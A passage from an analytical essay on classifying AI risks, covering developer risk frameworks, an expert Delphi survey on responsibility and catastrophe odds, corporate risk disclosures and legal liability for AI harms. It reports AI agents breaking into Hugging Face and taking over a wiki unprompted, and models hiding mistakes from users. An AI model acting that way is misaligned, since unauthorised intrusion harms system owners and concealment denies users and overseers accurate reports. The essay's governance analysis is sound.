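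None of these company lists has a category for wrongdoing by the developer itself. A chief executive who used the company's model to help seize power would be neither an outside attacker nor a misaligned system. The omission is understandable, since a company can hardly be trusted to police its own leaders, but it means that someone outside the company has to police them.

OpenAI has been changing its frameworks since its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the intrusion as one of two reasons for strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. The other is early evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is rewriting its Preparedness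 Framework and that its new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) arranges protections by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and safeguards against both misuse and misalignment once the public can use it. Arranging protections by stage makes it less important to classify a risk correctly in advance.

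An incident's category can still determine whether the public hears about it. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, and the company didn't disclose it. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI later explained that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. In September, the company published six reports along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which creates a separate process for reporting such behaviour. One of the reports describes models that hid their mistakes from users. The new category closes a gap, but OpenAI still decides which behaviour belongs in it.

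### Who should act, according to 272 experts

The person who causes a harm is not always the one best placed to prevent it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts who should deal with each of the 24 types of risk in the MIT repository. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

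The experts rated seven roles from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI had a median rating of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 on most. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable.

MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that these responsibility ratings combined three things: whether an actor should lead efforts against a risk, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how much it contributes to the harm. A regulator can therefore score highly on a risk it did nothing to cause. Unlike Critch and Tsimerman's list of who might intend harm, the survey covered who should prevent it, and its seven roles don't include terrorists, hostile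 states or AI systems.

The experts also estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, first if nobody took further measures against AI risks and then if governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives rounded figures for five of the risks.

| Risk | No further measures | Pragmatic measures | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
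| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% | About 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | About 45% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | About 40% |
| Misalignment | 17% | 9% | About 45% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% | About 60% |

Misuse and structural risks don't differ clearly in how easy they are to reduce, which suggests that the category doesn't determine this. The largest and smallest reductions in the table are both for structural risks, and the reductions for misuse and misalignment are about equal. The first row also combines categories, because Saeri and colleagues defined "dangerous capabilities" to include harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and technical failures.

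The estimates are rough. A catastrophe could mean events as different as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democratic norms. The survey also did not specify any measures, so the experts may have imagined different ones. The figures are better evidence of how experts rank the risks than of how likely a catastrophe is.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

A later study, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), compared these opinions with what companies tell the public. It examined documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The estimate for the top 1,000 was 62%, with a 95% range of 54% to 70%.

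Companies acknowledged risks from attackers and familiar product faults much more often than misalignment or competition. Among the top 100, 41% acknowledged discrimination and 35% acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, but none acknowledged the danger of racing to deploy AI. Only two acknowledged misalignment, and both were developers of general-purpose AI. Of the 13 such developers, 11 acknowledged discrimination. The researchers found no apparent link between how responsible the experts considered a type of company for a risk and whether such companies acknowledged it.

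A company may acknowledge a risk without managing it, or manage it without acknowledging it. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed, and the researchers gathered most of the documents in early 2026, before the intrusions of that summer became public. Seventy-one of the top 100 companies reported some measure against AI risks but rarely stated which risk it was for, a more telling result for anyone who hopes that categories lead to remedies.

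### Guilty minds, negligence and strict liability

In law, the category can determine whether there is a criminal case. Many serious crimes require a guilty mind, such as intention or knowledge. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Someone who orders an AI agent to break into a company's computers easily meets that description, because they are using the agent as a tool. If the agent breaks in unprompted, its developer may not have intended the access, and a court could not convict the agent because it is not a legal person.

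TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* (2026), an opinion piece by Anna Collard of the security company KnowBe4, argues that investigators will examine the organisation's conduct. They can ask whether it understood what the agent could do, whether it could have foreseen the intrusion, and whether it took reasonable precautions. Collard adds that "misconfiguration", which can make an incident sound like bad luck, may be evidence that a company failed in its duty.

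These are mainly questions of negligence, which doesn't require anyone to have wanted the harm. The victim generally has to show that the company owed a duty of care, fell short of it and caused damage as a result. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. If checking a test environment costs $100,000 and lowers the chance of a $5 million intrusion from 10% to 1%, the check prevents $450,000 of expected harm. A company that skips it is careless by this test, whether the intrusion counts as misalignment or as an accident.

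If the company does the check and the intrusion happens anyway, the victim may have no claim in negligence. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay despite its care. The remaining 1% chance amounts to $50,000 of expected harm, and a company liable for that amount would run the test only if the test was worth more. Strict liability therefore affects how much risky activity a company undertakes, as well as how careful it is. But it could also discourage tests that reveal dangerous behaviour before a model goes on sale.

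Courts have long applied strict liability to wild animals and to some unusually dangerous activities, but it is not the general rule for software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, sold from December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company could not use it if an AI agent broke into its servers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) deals with the missing guilty mind in another way. It requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Lawyers can apply this without deciding whether the model has a mind, but they still have to imagine a human with the relevant intention, because killing someone by accident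 is not murder.

Liability works least well for the largest harms. A company with $100 billion in assets that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. After an omnicide, no lawsuit would be possible. With structural harms, a victim may be unable to prove that the harm depended on any one of ten competing developers. In both situations, rules that apply before the harm, such as required safeguards or compulsory insurance, are likely to do more than a court can afterwards.
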